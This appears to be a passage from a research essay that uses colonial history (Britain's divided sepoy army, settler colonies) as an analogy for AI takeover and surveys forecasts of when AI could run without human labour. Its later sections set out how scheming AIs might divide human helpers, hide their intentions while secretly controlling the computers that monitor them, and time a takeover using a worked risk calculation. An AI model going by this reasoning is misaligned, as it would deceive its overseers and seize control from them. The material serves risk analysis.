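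### Why Britain did not replace the sepoys

Charles Buxton, a member of parliament, asked in July 1859 why Britain should rearm people who had just mutinied. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, he argued that India faced no serious threat of invasion and that the danger came from its own army. He said that even an overwhelming British force would not stop an Indian regiment from mutinying once the idea had spread.

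Lord Stanley, who had served on the commission, answered that India still needed a strong army, though he expected to reduce it later. He also argued for keeping Indian soldiers because one European cost as much as eight of them. On that estimate, an all-European army of 270,000 would have cost about 2.6 times as much as the commission's mixed army of the same size. It would also have needed a constant supply of recruits. Buxton cited statistics suggesting that nearly 6,000 of the proposed 80,000 Europeans, or about one in thirteen, would die every year. Britain could hardly have spared another 190,000 men for India. In another debate that month, Hansard records a speaker who doubted that Britain could put even 25,000 men into the field to defend itself.

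European soldiers could bargain too. When the Crown took over the East India Company's European soldiers, they complained that the new terms were worse than those they had signed up for. The government granted them some of their old privileges to avoid a mutiny, according to *Composition of the British Army after the Mutiny*. If a conqueror replaces local soldiers with its own people, the replacements may therefore have leverage as well.

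Dividing the sepoys was cheaper and worked for a long time. David counts twenty mutinies in Indian forces between 1858 and 1947, none before 1886 and half during the two world wars. The fifteen from the 1880s to the 1930s each involved at most one regiment, and most were peaceful protests over pay, promotion or conditions. Sepoys attacked their officers in only one of them, at Singapore in 1915.

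But potential recruits could still refuse to enlist. By the late 1870s most regiments were short of men, and the commander of the Madras army blamed pay that had fallen behind what other jobs offered. The government raised a sepoy's basic pay to nine rupees in 1895 and eleven in 1911. Sepoys were much less able to mutiny together for higher pay, but the government still had to offer enough to attract recruits.

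Britain did not reduce its dependence on Indian soldiers much further. In 1930 a minister told parliament that there were 2.4 Indian soldiers for each British one (Hansard, 1930). The Peel Commission's plan had implied the same overall ratio, although the minister warned that the figures were not strictly comparable because the army had changed so much. During the Second World War the Indian Army grew to more than two million men, far more than Britain could have replaced.

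### The naval mutiny of 1946

In February 1946 sailors of the Royal Indian Navy in Bombay went on strike over bad food, abuse by officers and British rule. On the 17th they refused their dinner, and the next morning none reported for work. According to Open, they then seized 22 ships around Bombay harbour and replaced the British ensign with the flags of the Congress party, the Muslim League and the Communist Party. The protest spread to nearly all the navy's ships and bases.

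The three flags suggested that Hindus and Muslims could still act together, which was bad news for a government that relied on keeping its soldiers divided. But the Indian parties did not want the armed forces to start a revolution. Congress leaders wanted to negotiate independence and inherit a disciplined military, so they helped persuade the sailors to surrender. The mutiny lasted less than a week, and most of the army continued to obey orders.

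Historians disagree about how much the mutiny contributed to Britain's withdrawal the following year, and The Indian Express calls its role a matter of debate. Those who think it was decisive often cite Clement Attlee, the prime minister at the time, who supposedly said later that Britain left mainly because Indian soldiers and sailors were no longer loyal. DailyO's *How Gandhi, Patel and Nehru colluded with Brits to suppress Naval Mutiny* (2015) traces the story to a 1976 letter in which a former chief justice of Calcutta recalled a conversation with Attlee twenty years earlier, which makes it weak evidence.

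The timing also suggests that the mutiny was not the main cause. In January 1946, before the sailors went on strike, the British cabinet had already decided to send ministers to India to negotiate a transfer of power. Britain was also deeply in debt and faced a mass independence movement. The mutiny could still have made delay look more dangerous, because Britain would have needed Indian troops to suppress a large revolt and now had less reason to trust them. Indian soldiers and sailors probably helped shorten British rule, but they did not end it alone.

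### Robinson's theory of collaboration

In his 1972 essay *Non-European Foundations of European Imperialism*, the British historian Ronald Robinson argued that local collaborators explained both the strength and the end of such empires. Europeans sent too few people overseas to govern by themselves, so they needed local rulers, officials, merchants and soldiers to help create the empires and keep them running. These collaborators could bargain for something in return, and their bargains determined much of what colonial rule was like. When nationalist movements won over too many of them, the Europeans had to leave.

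The theory explains why British power in India could survive a lost battle more easily than the loss of its Indian clerks and soldiers. In the introduction to *Cooperation and Empire*, Bührer, Eichmann and colleagues accept its main point, which they call partly a truism but one that most earlier historians had ignored. They also think Robinson drew too sharp a line between colonisers and colonised and paid too much attention to elites. Colonial governments often used force when cooperation failed, so many people who worked for them had little bargaining power.

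Robinson's account of how empires ended is also hard to test if historians can tell that a ruler ran out of collaborators only after the ruler has left. The Indian rebellion of 1857 is a better test. Britain lost most of its Bengal infantry in a few months but kept India because Punjabis, Gurkhas and others would still fight for it. Britain needed collaborators throughout, but not any particular group.

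Suppose an empire needs 100,000 local soldiers and can recruit up to 60,000 from each of three regions. If one region refuses, the other two can still supply 120,000, so a single region has little leverage. If two refuse, the empire has only 60,000 and could fall. Wood's policy was meant to keep regions from acting together.

### Which method copying resembles

A conqueror can reduce its helpers' leverage by replacing them or by dividing them. Spain did some of each in Mexico. In India, Britain mainly divided its sepoys, because European soldiers were too expensive and too few to replace them.

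An AI that used copies of itself as clerks or interpreters would no longer need humans for those jobs. The humans could not regain their leverage by uniting, as the three regions could. The high cost and short supply of replacements stopped Britain, but they would matter much less for this kind of work. Copies could still cause trouble if their goals came to differ, as the East India Company's European soldiers did when they disliked their new terms of service.

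An AI without enough robots for physical work would be closer to Britain's position. It would still need people but could divide them, for instance by buying from rival suppliers. Copies might make this easier, because a different copy could deal with each group and learn what it feared about the others. The AI would need to keep its human helpers divided only until it had enough robots to replace them, whereas Britain had to rely on its divided army for ninety years after the mutiny.

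## Settlers who brought their own population

Britain never had enough of its own people in India to replace the sepoys. In North America, Australia and New Zealand, British settlers and their descendants eventually outnumbered the local people many times over. Historians call it settler colonialism when incomers replace the local population on the land instead of living off its labour. Settlers could multiply, so they are a closer parallel to an AI that can copy itself than Cortés or the East India Company is.

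### Land instead of labour

In *Settler colonialism and the elimination of the native* (2006), the Australian historian Patrick Wolfe gave the best-known explanation of why settlers treated local people differently than other conquerors did. He thought settlers came mainly for land. A conqueror who lives on tribute loses income when the people who pay it die or leave, but a settler who wants to farm their fields gains. By "elimination" Wolfe meant killing people, driving them out, or absorbing them until they no longer counted as a separate people. He called invasion "a structure not an event" because he saw elimination as continuing for generations after the first landing.

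Settlers still needed workers. *The Settler Complex* (Wolfe, 2013) describes how they usually tried to make local people work for them and soon gave up. Many local people died of diseases the settlers had brought, and those forced to work could escape to friends nearby. It also made no sense for settlers to depend on people they were trying to displace. So they brought in workers from elsewhere, often as slaves, convicts or indentured labourers. These workers had much less leverage because they were far from home and had nowhere to run to. In Fiji, colonists called the Fijians unfit for such work and replaced them with South Asians, while planters in Queensland used Fijians to avoid relying on Aboriginal people.

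In Robinson's theory of empire, the white colonist was the ideal collaborator. Settlers shared Britain's language and habits and wanted to trade with it, so Britain seldom had to win them over. They could still defect, as the American colonists did in 1776.

The population figures show how quickly the balance could change:

| Place | Year | Indigenous people | Newcomers |
|---|---|---|---|
| American South | 1685 | 200,000 | 50,000 |
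| American South | 1790 | 56,000 | 1.6 million |
| Tasmania | 1803 | perhaps 3,000–7,000 | about 50 |
| Tasmania | 1830 | a few hundred | 24,000 |
| New Zealand | 1840 | about 80,000 | 2,000 |
| New Zealand | 1858 | 56,000 | 59,000 |
| New Zealand | 1896 | 42,000 | 700,000 |

The American figures are rounded from estimates by the historian Peter Wood and include enslaved Africans among the newcomers. The earliest figures for Tasmania and New Zealand are also estimates.

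### Eastern North America

The first English settlers could not feed themselves. The hundred or so who founded Jamestown, Virginia, in 1607 lived partly on maize from the Powhatans, a confederacy of perhaps 14,000 people. In the winter of 1609–10 the Powhatans stopped supplying food and besieged the fort, and only about 60 people inside survived. In 1622 they killed 347 settlers in a day, more than a quarter of the colony. But London, which the Powhatans could not reach, kept sending people. More than 6,000 had crossed by 1624, though only about 1,200 of them were still alive.

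Later the colonies grew more by births than by migration. In 1751 Benjamin Franklin estimated that more than a million English people lived in North America, though only about 80,000 had crossed the sea. He expected that population to double every 25 years.

Further inland, nations such as the Haudenosaunee (Iroquois) and the Creeks stayed independent for much of the eighteenth century by dealing with more than one empire. In 1701 the Haudenosaunee made peace with France while keeping their ties with the English, and afterwards took gifts from both. French traders also needed Native hunters to supply furs, but British farmers wanted their hunting grounds.

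France gave up its lands east of the Mississippi in 1763. The British commander, Jeffery Amherst, had already cut the gifts of gunpowder and other goods to Native nations, since he no longer had to outbid the French. Nations around the Great Lakes and the Ohio then captured eight British forts. Britain resumed the gifts and forbade settlement beyond the Appalachians. These nations therefore still had some leverage without a French ally, because they could make war expensive for a government trying to save money.

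After American independence, British officials in Canada still armed some of the Native nations that fought the United States, but they stopped after 1815, and Spain left Florida in 1821. The United States had 3.9 million people in 1790 and 12.9 million in 1830, when Congress passed the Indian Removal Act. About 500 Cherokee had helped Andrew Jackson win the Battle of Horseshoe Bend in 1814, but as president he supported the Cherokee's expulsion. The government uprooted some 70,000 people from five south-eastern nations, according to a figure cited by Wolfe. Slaveholders moved hundreds of thousands of enslaved people into the region to grow cotton.

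### Tasmania

The Aboriginal people of Tasmania were few and had no rival empire to turn to. At first the British colony was weak too. Its hungry settlers ate a lot of kangaroo, and seal hunters on the islands to the north relied on the skills of Aboriginal women, many of whom they had abducted. But during the 1820s the colony grew from about 5,000 people to 24,000, many of them convicts, and its sheep spread over the hunting grounds. In the war that followed, Aboriginal people killed more than 200 colonists. The colonists killed several hundred Aboriginal people, probably more, and by 1831 only a few hundred Aboriginal people were left.

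Even then the colonists could not capture most of them by force. In 1830 about 2,200 soldiers, convicts and settlers formed a line across the island to drive the survivors into a corner, and captured two people. A lay preacher travelled with Aboriginal guides, including a young woman called Truganini, and together they persuaded most of the survivors to come with them. The government exiled about 200 people to Flinders Island. In 1846 some of the exiles petitioned Queen Victoria, saying that they had given up their country under an agreement. A year later only 47 of the exiles were alive. Today's Aboriginal community descends largely from the women who had lived with the seal hunters.

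So the colony needed local guides even in a conquest this one-sided, but only a few, and only until the last groups had surrendered. The guides therefore had little power to make it keep its promises.

### New Zealand

In 1840 Māori outnumbered Europeans in New Zealand by about forty to one. They had bought thousands of muskets from traders and knew how to use them, having fought one another for decades. They also grew much of the newcomers' food and guided them inland. William Hobson, whom Britain sent to acquire the country, had only a handful of police, so he needed the chiefs' consent.

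More than 500 chiefs signed the Treaty of Waitangi. The English text gave the Crown sovereignty and guaranteed Māori their land. The Māori text gave the Crown a more limited right to govern and left the chiefs full authority over their lands and villages. The two sides understood their agreement differently, as Tlaxcala and Spain had.

Māori still held most of the North Island in 1860, although they had been dealing with a single empire for twenty years. This suggests that arms and numbers could give local people leverage even when they had no rival power to turn to. But by then settlers outnumbered them. In the wars of the 1860s over land and authority, the Crown fielded as many as 18,000 troops. Some Māori fought alongside the Crown because the other side were old enemies or because they hoped to protect their own land. The colony relied on them more as Britain withdrew its regiments to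 save money.

Their rewards were uneven. Ngāti Porou, an east coast people who supplied many of these fighters, kept most of their land. Elsewhere the government confiscated more than a million hectares, some of it from people who had stayed neutral or fought for the Crown. In 1867 Māori received four seats in parliament, which gave them a voice but too few votes to block a law. The treaty regained some force much later. Schayegh (2024), in *Settler colonial studies*, describes the Waitangi Tribunal, a permanent commission that grew out of Māori protest and investigates breaches of the treaty.

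### Settlers who kept needing workers

Schayegh collects the objections of historians who say Wolfe's theory leaves out much of the work and bargaining that indigenous people did. Settler economies used the coerced and unpaid labour of indigenous people alongside that of families, slaves, convicts and contract workers. Governments in Australia and the United States also enlisted native police. Wolfe modelled his theory on Australia, where the violence was extreme and nearly all the settlers were British, so it fits other places less well.

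Wolfe made an exception for the Australian cattle industry, which depended on Aboriginal workers. In 1966 Gurindji stockmen in the Northern Territory went on strike for equal pay, and they succeeded with the help of trade unions. Many cattle stations later cut their Aboriginal workforce, partly because higher wages made helicopters and motorbikes better value by comparison.

A more serious problem is that Wolfe's school counts a place as a settler colony only if the settlers became a majority and won independence. Studying only the colonies where replacement succeeded makes it look inevitable. The definition leaves out French Algeria, which had about a million settlers and roughly nine times as many Muslims when war broke out in 1954. Most of the settlers left when Algeria became independent in 1962. The definition also leaves out South Africa, where white people were never much more than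 a fifth of the population. South African mines and farms depended on black labour, and strikes by black workers added to the pressure that ended white rule.

According to *Settler Economies in World History*, the successful cases shared a temperate climate, plentiful land, mass migration and an indigenous population that settlers had pushed aside and sometimes decimated. *Endogenous Processes of Colonial Settlement* (2016) adds that local people helped shape the outcome and that early success attracted later settlers. A people that made the first years hard for settlers might therefore have prevented some of the later migration, though the Powhatans made those years very hard and did not prevent it.

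### Whether a population is worth sparing

In the 2023 interview, Patel suggested to Shulman that conquerors do not kill everyone because much of a region's value lies in its people, and that an AI might not have this reason. Shulman replied that it depends. A lion might gain from killing a rival, but it could die in the attempt, and it would remove only one of many competitors while the others looked on. Divided AI factions might avoid war for the same reason. The risk of fighting would protect people only if they could seriously damage an AI. Shulman also said that killing everyone would temporarily leave an AI with fewer workers to build robots, which would only give it a reason to delay.

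Patel's point depends on how many settlers the conqueror has. Suppose the people of a district pay him 40 units a year in tribute, and that settlers farming all of it would pay 100. If he has enough settlers for only a quarter of the land, he would lose 15 units a year by driving the local people out, because he would collect 25 instead of 40. If he has enough for all of it, he would gain 60. The local people produce the same amount in both cases, but they are worth keeping to him only while he is short of settlers.

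Being valuable also does little to protect people from cruelty. Wolfe contrasts Native Americans, whom settlers wanted out of the way, with enslaved Africans, whose owners kept them alive as property. The enslaved population of the United States kept growing after imports ended in 1808, but being worth more did not make enslaved people any freer. King Leopold II of Belgium ran the Congo from 1885 to 1908 on forced African labour. His managers needed a workforce but still killed individual workers, and by the figures Schayegh quotes, hundreds of thousands or even millions of people died under his rule.

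### Property without leverage

People whose labour nobody needs might still keep their property if robbing them would frighten other owners. Guive Assadi, chief of staff at the AI company Mechanize, made this case in a February 2026 interview with Filan, *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*. He would let advanced AI systems earn wages and own property, so that they would come to rely on the same property system as people and hesitate to damage it. For example, the other 49 American states could change the constitution and share out Alaska's wealth, about a trillion dollars, but every other owner would then wonder who was next and have less reason to work or invest. With their property secure, people could live on rents and dividends even if no AI wanted to hire them.

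Daniel Filan, the interviewer, objected that AI systems could distinguish between owners who still did something useful and owners who did not. Assadi answered that newer models will probably make each AI obsolete too, so none would want a rule that lets others rob the useless. Filan also worried that once one AI had seized human property, the rest would have less reason not to do the same. Assadi found this somewhat concerning, but thought the AIs might police one another.

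The argument holds only if there are many AI systems that differ from one another and care about keeping what they own. Copies of one model might not mind if a successor with the same goals took everything. Assadi accepts that property rights would do little against a single AI able to meet all its own needs. He puts the risk of an outcome such as human extinction or slavery at 5 to 10 per cent if AI systems get property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't.

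Assadi also thinks conquerors have taken everything less often than writers on AI risk suppose. Aztec royals became Spanish nobles, and the rulers of Hyderabad kept their lands until 1948. The Mongols considered turning northern China into pasture until an adviser, Yelü Chucai, pointed out that they could tax its people instead. But in all three conquests, the newcomers were few and needed local people to govern or pay taxes. Assadi says the Spaniards ennobled the Aztec royals to make the country easier to run. The examples therefore support his own idea no better than they support the idea that leverage protects property.

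The Cherokee are a harder case for Assadi. They had taken up modern farming and a government much like the American one, as Thomas Jefferson had wanted, and in 1832 the Supreme Court upheld their rights against Georgia. The United States expelled them anyway. Assadi calls this irrational, because it gave nations further west every reason never to trust the United States. It may have been irrational for the country as a whole, but Georgia gave away Cherokee land by lottery, and the winners gained a farm whatever happened in the west. The damage to its reputation doesn't seem to have hindered the country much either. It went on making treaties with western nations until 1871 and had conquered nearly all of them by 1890.

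Assadi considers Tasmania the closest case to what people fear from AI. He expects AI to be different because in Tasmania the gap in technology was enormous from the start and the two peoples had never shared a system of property. When Filan said that AI might eventually be that far ahead, Assadi replied that people and AI would by then have shared a system of property for a long time.

A shared legal system can do little to protect the weaker side, as in New Zealand. From 1865 a court converted Māori customary ownership into titles that individuals could sell, and settlers acquired a great deal of land through purchase and debt, without having to break the law. Māori had almost no say in writing that law. People might lose their property to AI in the same way if AI systems, or companies that relied on them, wrote the rules.

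### How far copies resemble settlers

Copying is much faster than birth or migration. New Zealand's settler population took 18 years to grow from 2,000 to 59,000. At its recent pace, the capacity to run AI agents would grow by the same factor in a little over two years. Māori had leverage from their numbers for about two decades. People might have much less time, and could easily misjudge how much if they considered only the number of copies running when they made their bargain.

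The settler cases support the fear that a conqueror able to multiply will stop needing allies, and that past service will not protect them. They also suggest that local people did best when they bargained early, while they still outnumbered the settlers. But settlers were growing their own food and raising their own children within a few years of landing, whereas an AI that multiplied only as software would still depend on people for chips and power, much as the Jamestown colonists depended on the Powhatans for maize in 1609.

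Disease also helped settlers in the Americas, and the ability to copy itself would not give an AI that advantage. Where local people remained a large majority, as in Algeria and South Africa, settlers never replaced them. An AI would face billions of people. It could try to cause an epidemic, but it would then lose the workers it still relied on.

AI that can copy itself might also need less of what people have than settlers did. A settler family needed the same fields and rivers as the family it displaced, whereas a data centre takes up little land. At first the AI would compete with people mainly for electricity and materials, but as the number of copies grew, the competition would become more like the settlers' competition for land.

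Indigenous nations could not cut off the supply of new settlers, because it came from across an ocean. The Powhatans, for example, could not stop ships from leaving London. New AI copies would need chips and electricity, and the chip factories and power stations are in countries that people govern. People could therefore cut off the supply of new copies. They would have to agree to do it, though, and at present companies and governments are competing to build more factories and power stations.

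## How long AI would depend on human labour

People can cut off the supply of new AI copies only while they still do the work in chip factories and power stations. Mohseni names two developments that would end AI's dependence on human labour: AI that can do all the work people do, and robots that can run the whole supply chain for computing. Forecasts of when AI could manage without people range from the early 2030s to never.

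### What keeps an AI running

A server with eight advanced AI chips draws about 12 kilowatts, as much as four electric kettles running continuously. Nearly all of this power turns into heat, which a cooling system has to remove. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* estimates that the server costs about $275,000 and that its share of the building, cooling, power supply and network adds roughly $150,000.

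Without electricity, the copies in a data centre would stop once its backup power ran out. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* points out that people can survive a long blackout but AI cannot. Without repairs, a data centre would lose more and more of its machines over months as pumps, fans and power supplies failed. Without new chips, the existing copies could probably run for years, but their number could not grow much. Power workers could therefore stop an AI much sooner than chip workers could.

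A chip begins as very pure quartz from specialised mines. Factories turn the quartz into silicon wafers, and lithography machines use light to print circuits on them. Thousands of technicians in Taiwan, the centre of advanced chipmaking, each know the quirks of particular machines. Other people build the data centres and power stations, drive lorries, climb poles to replace fibre-optic cables and crawl under floors to connect them.

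### Cotra's forecast

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, used her newsletter Planned Obsolescence to propose a milestone for the end of AI's dependence on human labour, which she called a self-sufficient AI population. The population includes AI systems and the chips, factories, power stations and robots that sustain them. It is self-sufficient if the AIs could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely after every human suddenly died.

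To pass this test, the AIs would have to keep the power on, replace whatever wore out, find new materials when a mine ran dry and cope with pollution from their own factories. They would also need enough robots already in place, because an AI that knew how to maintain a power grid might still fail if people had always done the work by hand.

Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and is more likely than not to exist within ten. She expects AI companies and chipmakers to automate their own work as soon as AI can do it, because they could then produce more at lower cost. The AI industry sells little that needs a regulator's approval and adopts new technology eagerly, so she doubts that rules, habits or physical bottlenecks would delay its automation by more than a couple of years. If a supplier was slow to automate, an AI company could take over the supplier's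 part of production.

An AI that killed everyone before it was self-sufficient would destroy itself too. But Cotra points out that AI systems could take and keep control of the world while people still did essential physical work. Britain similarly relied on Indian labour while it ruled India for ninety years after the mutiny. AI's dependence on human labour therefore protects people from extinction more than from conquest.

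### Lee's objections

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate in the magazine Asterisk, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagree by decades about when AI could sustain itself without people. Lee, a journalist who has written about robots and self-driving cars for years, puts the chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years at less than 10 per cent. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI never becomes self-sufficient.

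Lee's main evidence is that earlier robots spread slowly even after they worked. Six years before the debate, he visited a university where Starship's small wheeled robots delivered lunch. They worked well, and he wrote that they would soon be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since, but its robots are still far from everywhere, probably because repairs and human help use up the small profit on each delivery. Waymo's self-driving software handled about 99 per cent of situations ten years ago, but most taxis still have drivers. Lee thinks that once a humanoid robot has all the abilities of a human body, it would take another 10 to 20 years to reach 100 million or more affordable ones.

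Lee doubts that such a prototype is close. Human hands have many touch sensors and can grip an egg without crushing it. A human body can also work for decades and heals from cuts, whereas a robot may need a new elbow motor after a week. Companies therefore find it cheaper to bolt a simple robot to the floor and pay somebody to bring it parts. He expects this arrangement to last, with machines doing 95 to 99 per cent of a job and a person doing the rest.

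Cotra thinks humanoid robots are not very useful today mainly because their software is poor. The robot tests from the autumn of 2026 give her some support. The best programs failed at more than four fifths of new jobs in new rooms, and worn motors could not have caused the failures because the rooms were simulated. But a simulation cannot show how long a real robot would last, so the tests do not bear on Lee's point about repairs.

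They also disagree about knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the chip industry disappeared, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because it is valuable, and that a sufficiently intelligent AI could work out the rest by trial and error. Lee isn't sure companies would earn enough from doing so. He suspects that chip factories have already automated most of their routine work and keep people mainly to fix machines, so replacing those workers might save wages without producing many more chips. Cotra answers that chipmakers are not expanding fast enough to meet the demand she expects for AI chips within a year or two. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, also sees a shortage of trained workers as a bottleneck, at least in the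 United States.

Neither Cotra nor Lee thinks humanoid robots are the only way AI could replace human labour. Cotra suggests that a very intelligent AI might develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee accepts that a clever enough AI would probably find a way, but thinks it could take decades.

### How many people, and which ones

Cotra guesses that it takes tens of millions of people to sustain today's AI population. She considers this number more useful for policy than the date it reaches zero. If an AI needed only a few thousand people, it could look for that many willing helpers or coerce people into helping.

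It also matters whether those people need expertise. In one of Cotra's weaker milestones, a thousand unskilled workers wear cameras and earpieces, and an AI tells them what to do while millions of robots do the rest. Lee agrees that AI could run a society by directing workers like this a decade or more before robots could do everything, though he hopes people would refuse. But he thinks the AI would need far more than a thousand people, perhaps tens of millions, because the work is spread over the whole world. For example, a mine in Chile with one job that no robot can do would need somebody on site.

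People's leverage may depend more on how long their replacements take to train than on how many workers the AI needs, so a smaller workforce might have more leverage or less. A thousand specialists with no replacements could organise a strike more easily than ten million workers could. But if an AI could talk anyone through the job, it could replace all thousand from among the billions of people it did not employ. An AI that learned what the chip technicians know would reduce their leverage even if it still needed workers in every factory.

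### When people would add nothing

In a later post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra divides the automation of an industry into three stages. An industry reaches adequacy when machines could produce at least a little without any people. No major industry has reached this stage. Tractors have multiplied farm output, but they would stop if nobody worked on farms. An industry reaches parity when losing the AI would reduce output more than losing the people would. It reaches supremacy when output would rise if the people left. Chess is at this stage, since a person who helps a chess program can only agree with its moves or make them worse.

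Cotra applies these stages to AI research and to AI production, which covers everything from chip factories to power stations. She expects research to reach adequacy within a couple of years, parity about two years later and supremacy within another year. The resulting AI systems would probably learn physical skills from far less data than today's models need. Automating production would then mostly require building enough machines for them to operate. Once production reached supremacy, people would be "worse than useless" at any physical task with a measurable result, and every country would rely on an automated army. AI systems could then take over easily if they wanted to.

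People could still have a lot of leverage at parity. Suppose that chip production would fall by 95 per cent without AI and by 90 per cent without people. Chip production would have passed parity, but AI alone could make only a tenth as many chips. In the example from Mohseni's model, a deal that leaves people as well off as before AI remains possible until AI could produce 80 per cent of its full output alone. That point comes after adequacy but well before supremacy.

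### How fast robots could multiply

In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate how many robots the world could make if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. They assume that people run the factories, and they mostly leave out robots that build other robots.

By one estimate, manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and doubled their output every six months. This trend may be a poor guide to future growth, because it started from almost nothing and most buyers wanted the robots for research or publicity. Makers of robotic arms, an established product, double their output only about every eight years. In the most comparable past emergencies, the yearly growth multiple for production rose by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. American fighter plane production, for example, grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War and then 2.8-fold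 a year.

The scarcest parts are precision gears called reducers, which let a small motor move a heavy limb. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 of them. The world's entire supply would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year. New factories take at least six to nine months to build in China and usually more than two years in the West. If demand surged at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think the world could clearly make 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million.

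Making 10 million robots a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's plant in Texas, with 40,000 people to build them and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them. An AI would therefore need human workers to produce the robots that would replace them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also predicts that people will help build the first capable general-purpose robots, but adds that AI could design the robots and manage the workers.

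Growth could be much faster once robots built robots. In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, Shulman argues that growth would then depend on how quickly the machine economy could copy all its parts, and no longer on the size of the human workforce. Some complex living things copy themselves in days, so he thinks every few months could be a conservative guess for machines. *The Industrial Explosion*, a 2025 study from the research organisation Forethought, predicts that growth would speed up, with the number of robots doubling one to five times before their growth rate doubles. A commenter objected that a solar-powered factory could not copy itself faster than its panels could collect the energy to make the copy.

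In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, bases a newer estimate on American government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. He replaces every worker in the tables with robots and computers and calculates how fast the system could reproduce. Its output could double about once a year, or in well under two years allowing for construction time. He assumes that AI can do all the work and that production methods stay as they were in 2017. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* considers ways to go faster, such as leaving out everything in a factory that is there only for human workers.

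The first years would be slower, because today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too few machine tools. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, Binder finds that electricity and other utilities would take about four years to double, then about two to double again.

| Estimate | Main assumptions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lee | Robots spread about as slowly as self-driving cars | 10–20 years from a full prototype to 100 million or more robots |
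| Denain and Rivière | Demand surges at the end of 2027, and people run the factories | 1.5–3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, possibly 5–10 million |
| *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* | AI can do all work, factories run day and night, and a planner directs investment towards growth | More than 20 million robots after about four years and hundreds of millions after eight |

Binder's planner never invests in the wrong factory or waits for a permit, so Part 2 is better evidence of how fast the change could be than of how fast it is likely to be. A reader who shared an interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), similarly objected that the analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. One commenter on Part 1 thought advanced chip factories might hold back the whole expansion, since they are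 extremely complex and take years to build. Binder replied that chips make up only a small part of the capital the economy would need, but admitted he had not studied the question in detail.

An AI might become self-sufficient long before the economy doubled, because it would need only enough robots to keep its own supply chain going. If that work now takes 20 million people working 40 hours a week, 5 million robots could replace them by working 160 hours a week at human speed. Factories making 1.5 to 3 million robots a year could build that many in about two to three years. No robot can yet do this work, and many more would be needed if they broke down every week. But the example suggests that building the robots might take much less time than Lee expects. In that case, how long AI needed human labour would depend mostly on when a capable and durable robot existed.

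### The last few tasks

Jones and Tonetti (2026) argue in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* that weak links will restrain explosive economic growth. When production needs many different tasks, the ones that machines do badly hold back the rest.

Binder thinks this would matter less than it seems. If robots took over 19 of every 20 tasks, the workers they replaced could move to the remaining one, and production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of people. This assumes that those workers can learn the remaining task. A former lorry driver could probably carry parts to a robot, but might need years to learn to adjust a lithography machine.

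The remaining task would affect workers' leverage much more than growth. If nothing could leave the factory without it, the people who did it could stop all production, even though they did only a twentieth of the work. An economy could therefore grow explosively and still depend on these people, provided that they could act together and the AI could not quickly train others to replace them.

### Whether an AI would wait

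In the scenario that Shulman described to Patel, AI systems secretly control the computers that monitor them. They depend on human labour, but this does little to restrain them if they can wait, because people already provide it. The AIs are easiest to destroy at the beginning, so they have good reason to stay hidden while people build robots and factories for them.

Patel asked whether the long supply chains would make such AIs easy to disrupt. Shulman thought the supply chains would help humans a little if the AIs revealed themselves early, but if the AIs stayed hidden, the same supply chains would be building everything the AIs needed. He thought the main benefit of having so few chip factories was that governments could regulate AI development through them before any of this began.

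An AI would find it harder to build a separate robot industry in secret. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* estimates that such an industry would have to grow to about the size of the world economy. Chip factories would be the hardest part, and underground sites would have no sunlight for power. In Shulman's scenario, the factories are in the open, and the AIs have to hide only their intentions.

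Even that may be difficult while developers still control the training, because they keep adjusting a model towards answers that human evaluators rate highly. Conspiring AIs would therefore have to write convincing plans for suppressing a robot rebellion, and reveal evidence of their own plot whenever that earned a better rating. Shulman calls their situation "astonishingly difficult" and much harder than that of any human revolutionaries.

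An AI may also lose its chance to take over even if it goes undetected. *Can the AI afford to wait?* points out that training could change the AI's goals, which from its point of view could be as bad as defeat. This risk, along with competition from rival AIs, could lead less capable AIs to attempt a takeover sooner than people would otherwise expect.

Suppose an AI has a 10 per cent chance of winning if it acts now and a 90 per cent chance once it no longer needs people. Each year it waits, it runs some risk of discovery, retraining or replacement. If that risk is *h* and the wait lasts *n* years, its overall chance of winning by waiting is 0.9 × (1 − *h*)ⁿ. Waiting is better only while this is more than 0.1:

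| Years until the AI can do without people | Yearly risk above which it does better to act now |
|---|---|
| 5 | 36% |
| 10 | 20% |
| 50 | 4% |

If Lee's median of 50 years to self-sufficiency is right, even a small yearly risk of being caught or retrained would make waiting a poor plan. The AI would have to either seek human allies and act while it still needed people, or give up on taking over. If self-sufficiency is five or ten years away, a well-hidden AI might do better to wait until it could act without allies. Developers could raise the yearly risk by inspecting and retraining their models often. This might provoke AIs to try earlier, when they would be less likely to win.

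Companies replace their models so often that few would last five years, so waiting that long would make sense only if an AI's successors shared its goals. *Making deals with early schemers* discusses AIs that hide their goals until they can act on them, and finds it hard to say whether their successors would share those goals. An AI that cared about itself in particular would gain nothing from a successor's victory. An AI might try to shape its successor's goals, but it might fail, since its own developers failed to give it the goals they wanted.

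*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) uses a simpler model in which an AI compares the chance that people will shut it down with a cost, *C*, of confronting them. The model assumes that the AI always wins a confrontation, so the AI has no reason to wait until it is stronger. Dependence on people would increase *C*, since an AI that attacked the people who ran its power stations might lose its electricity.

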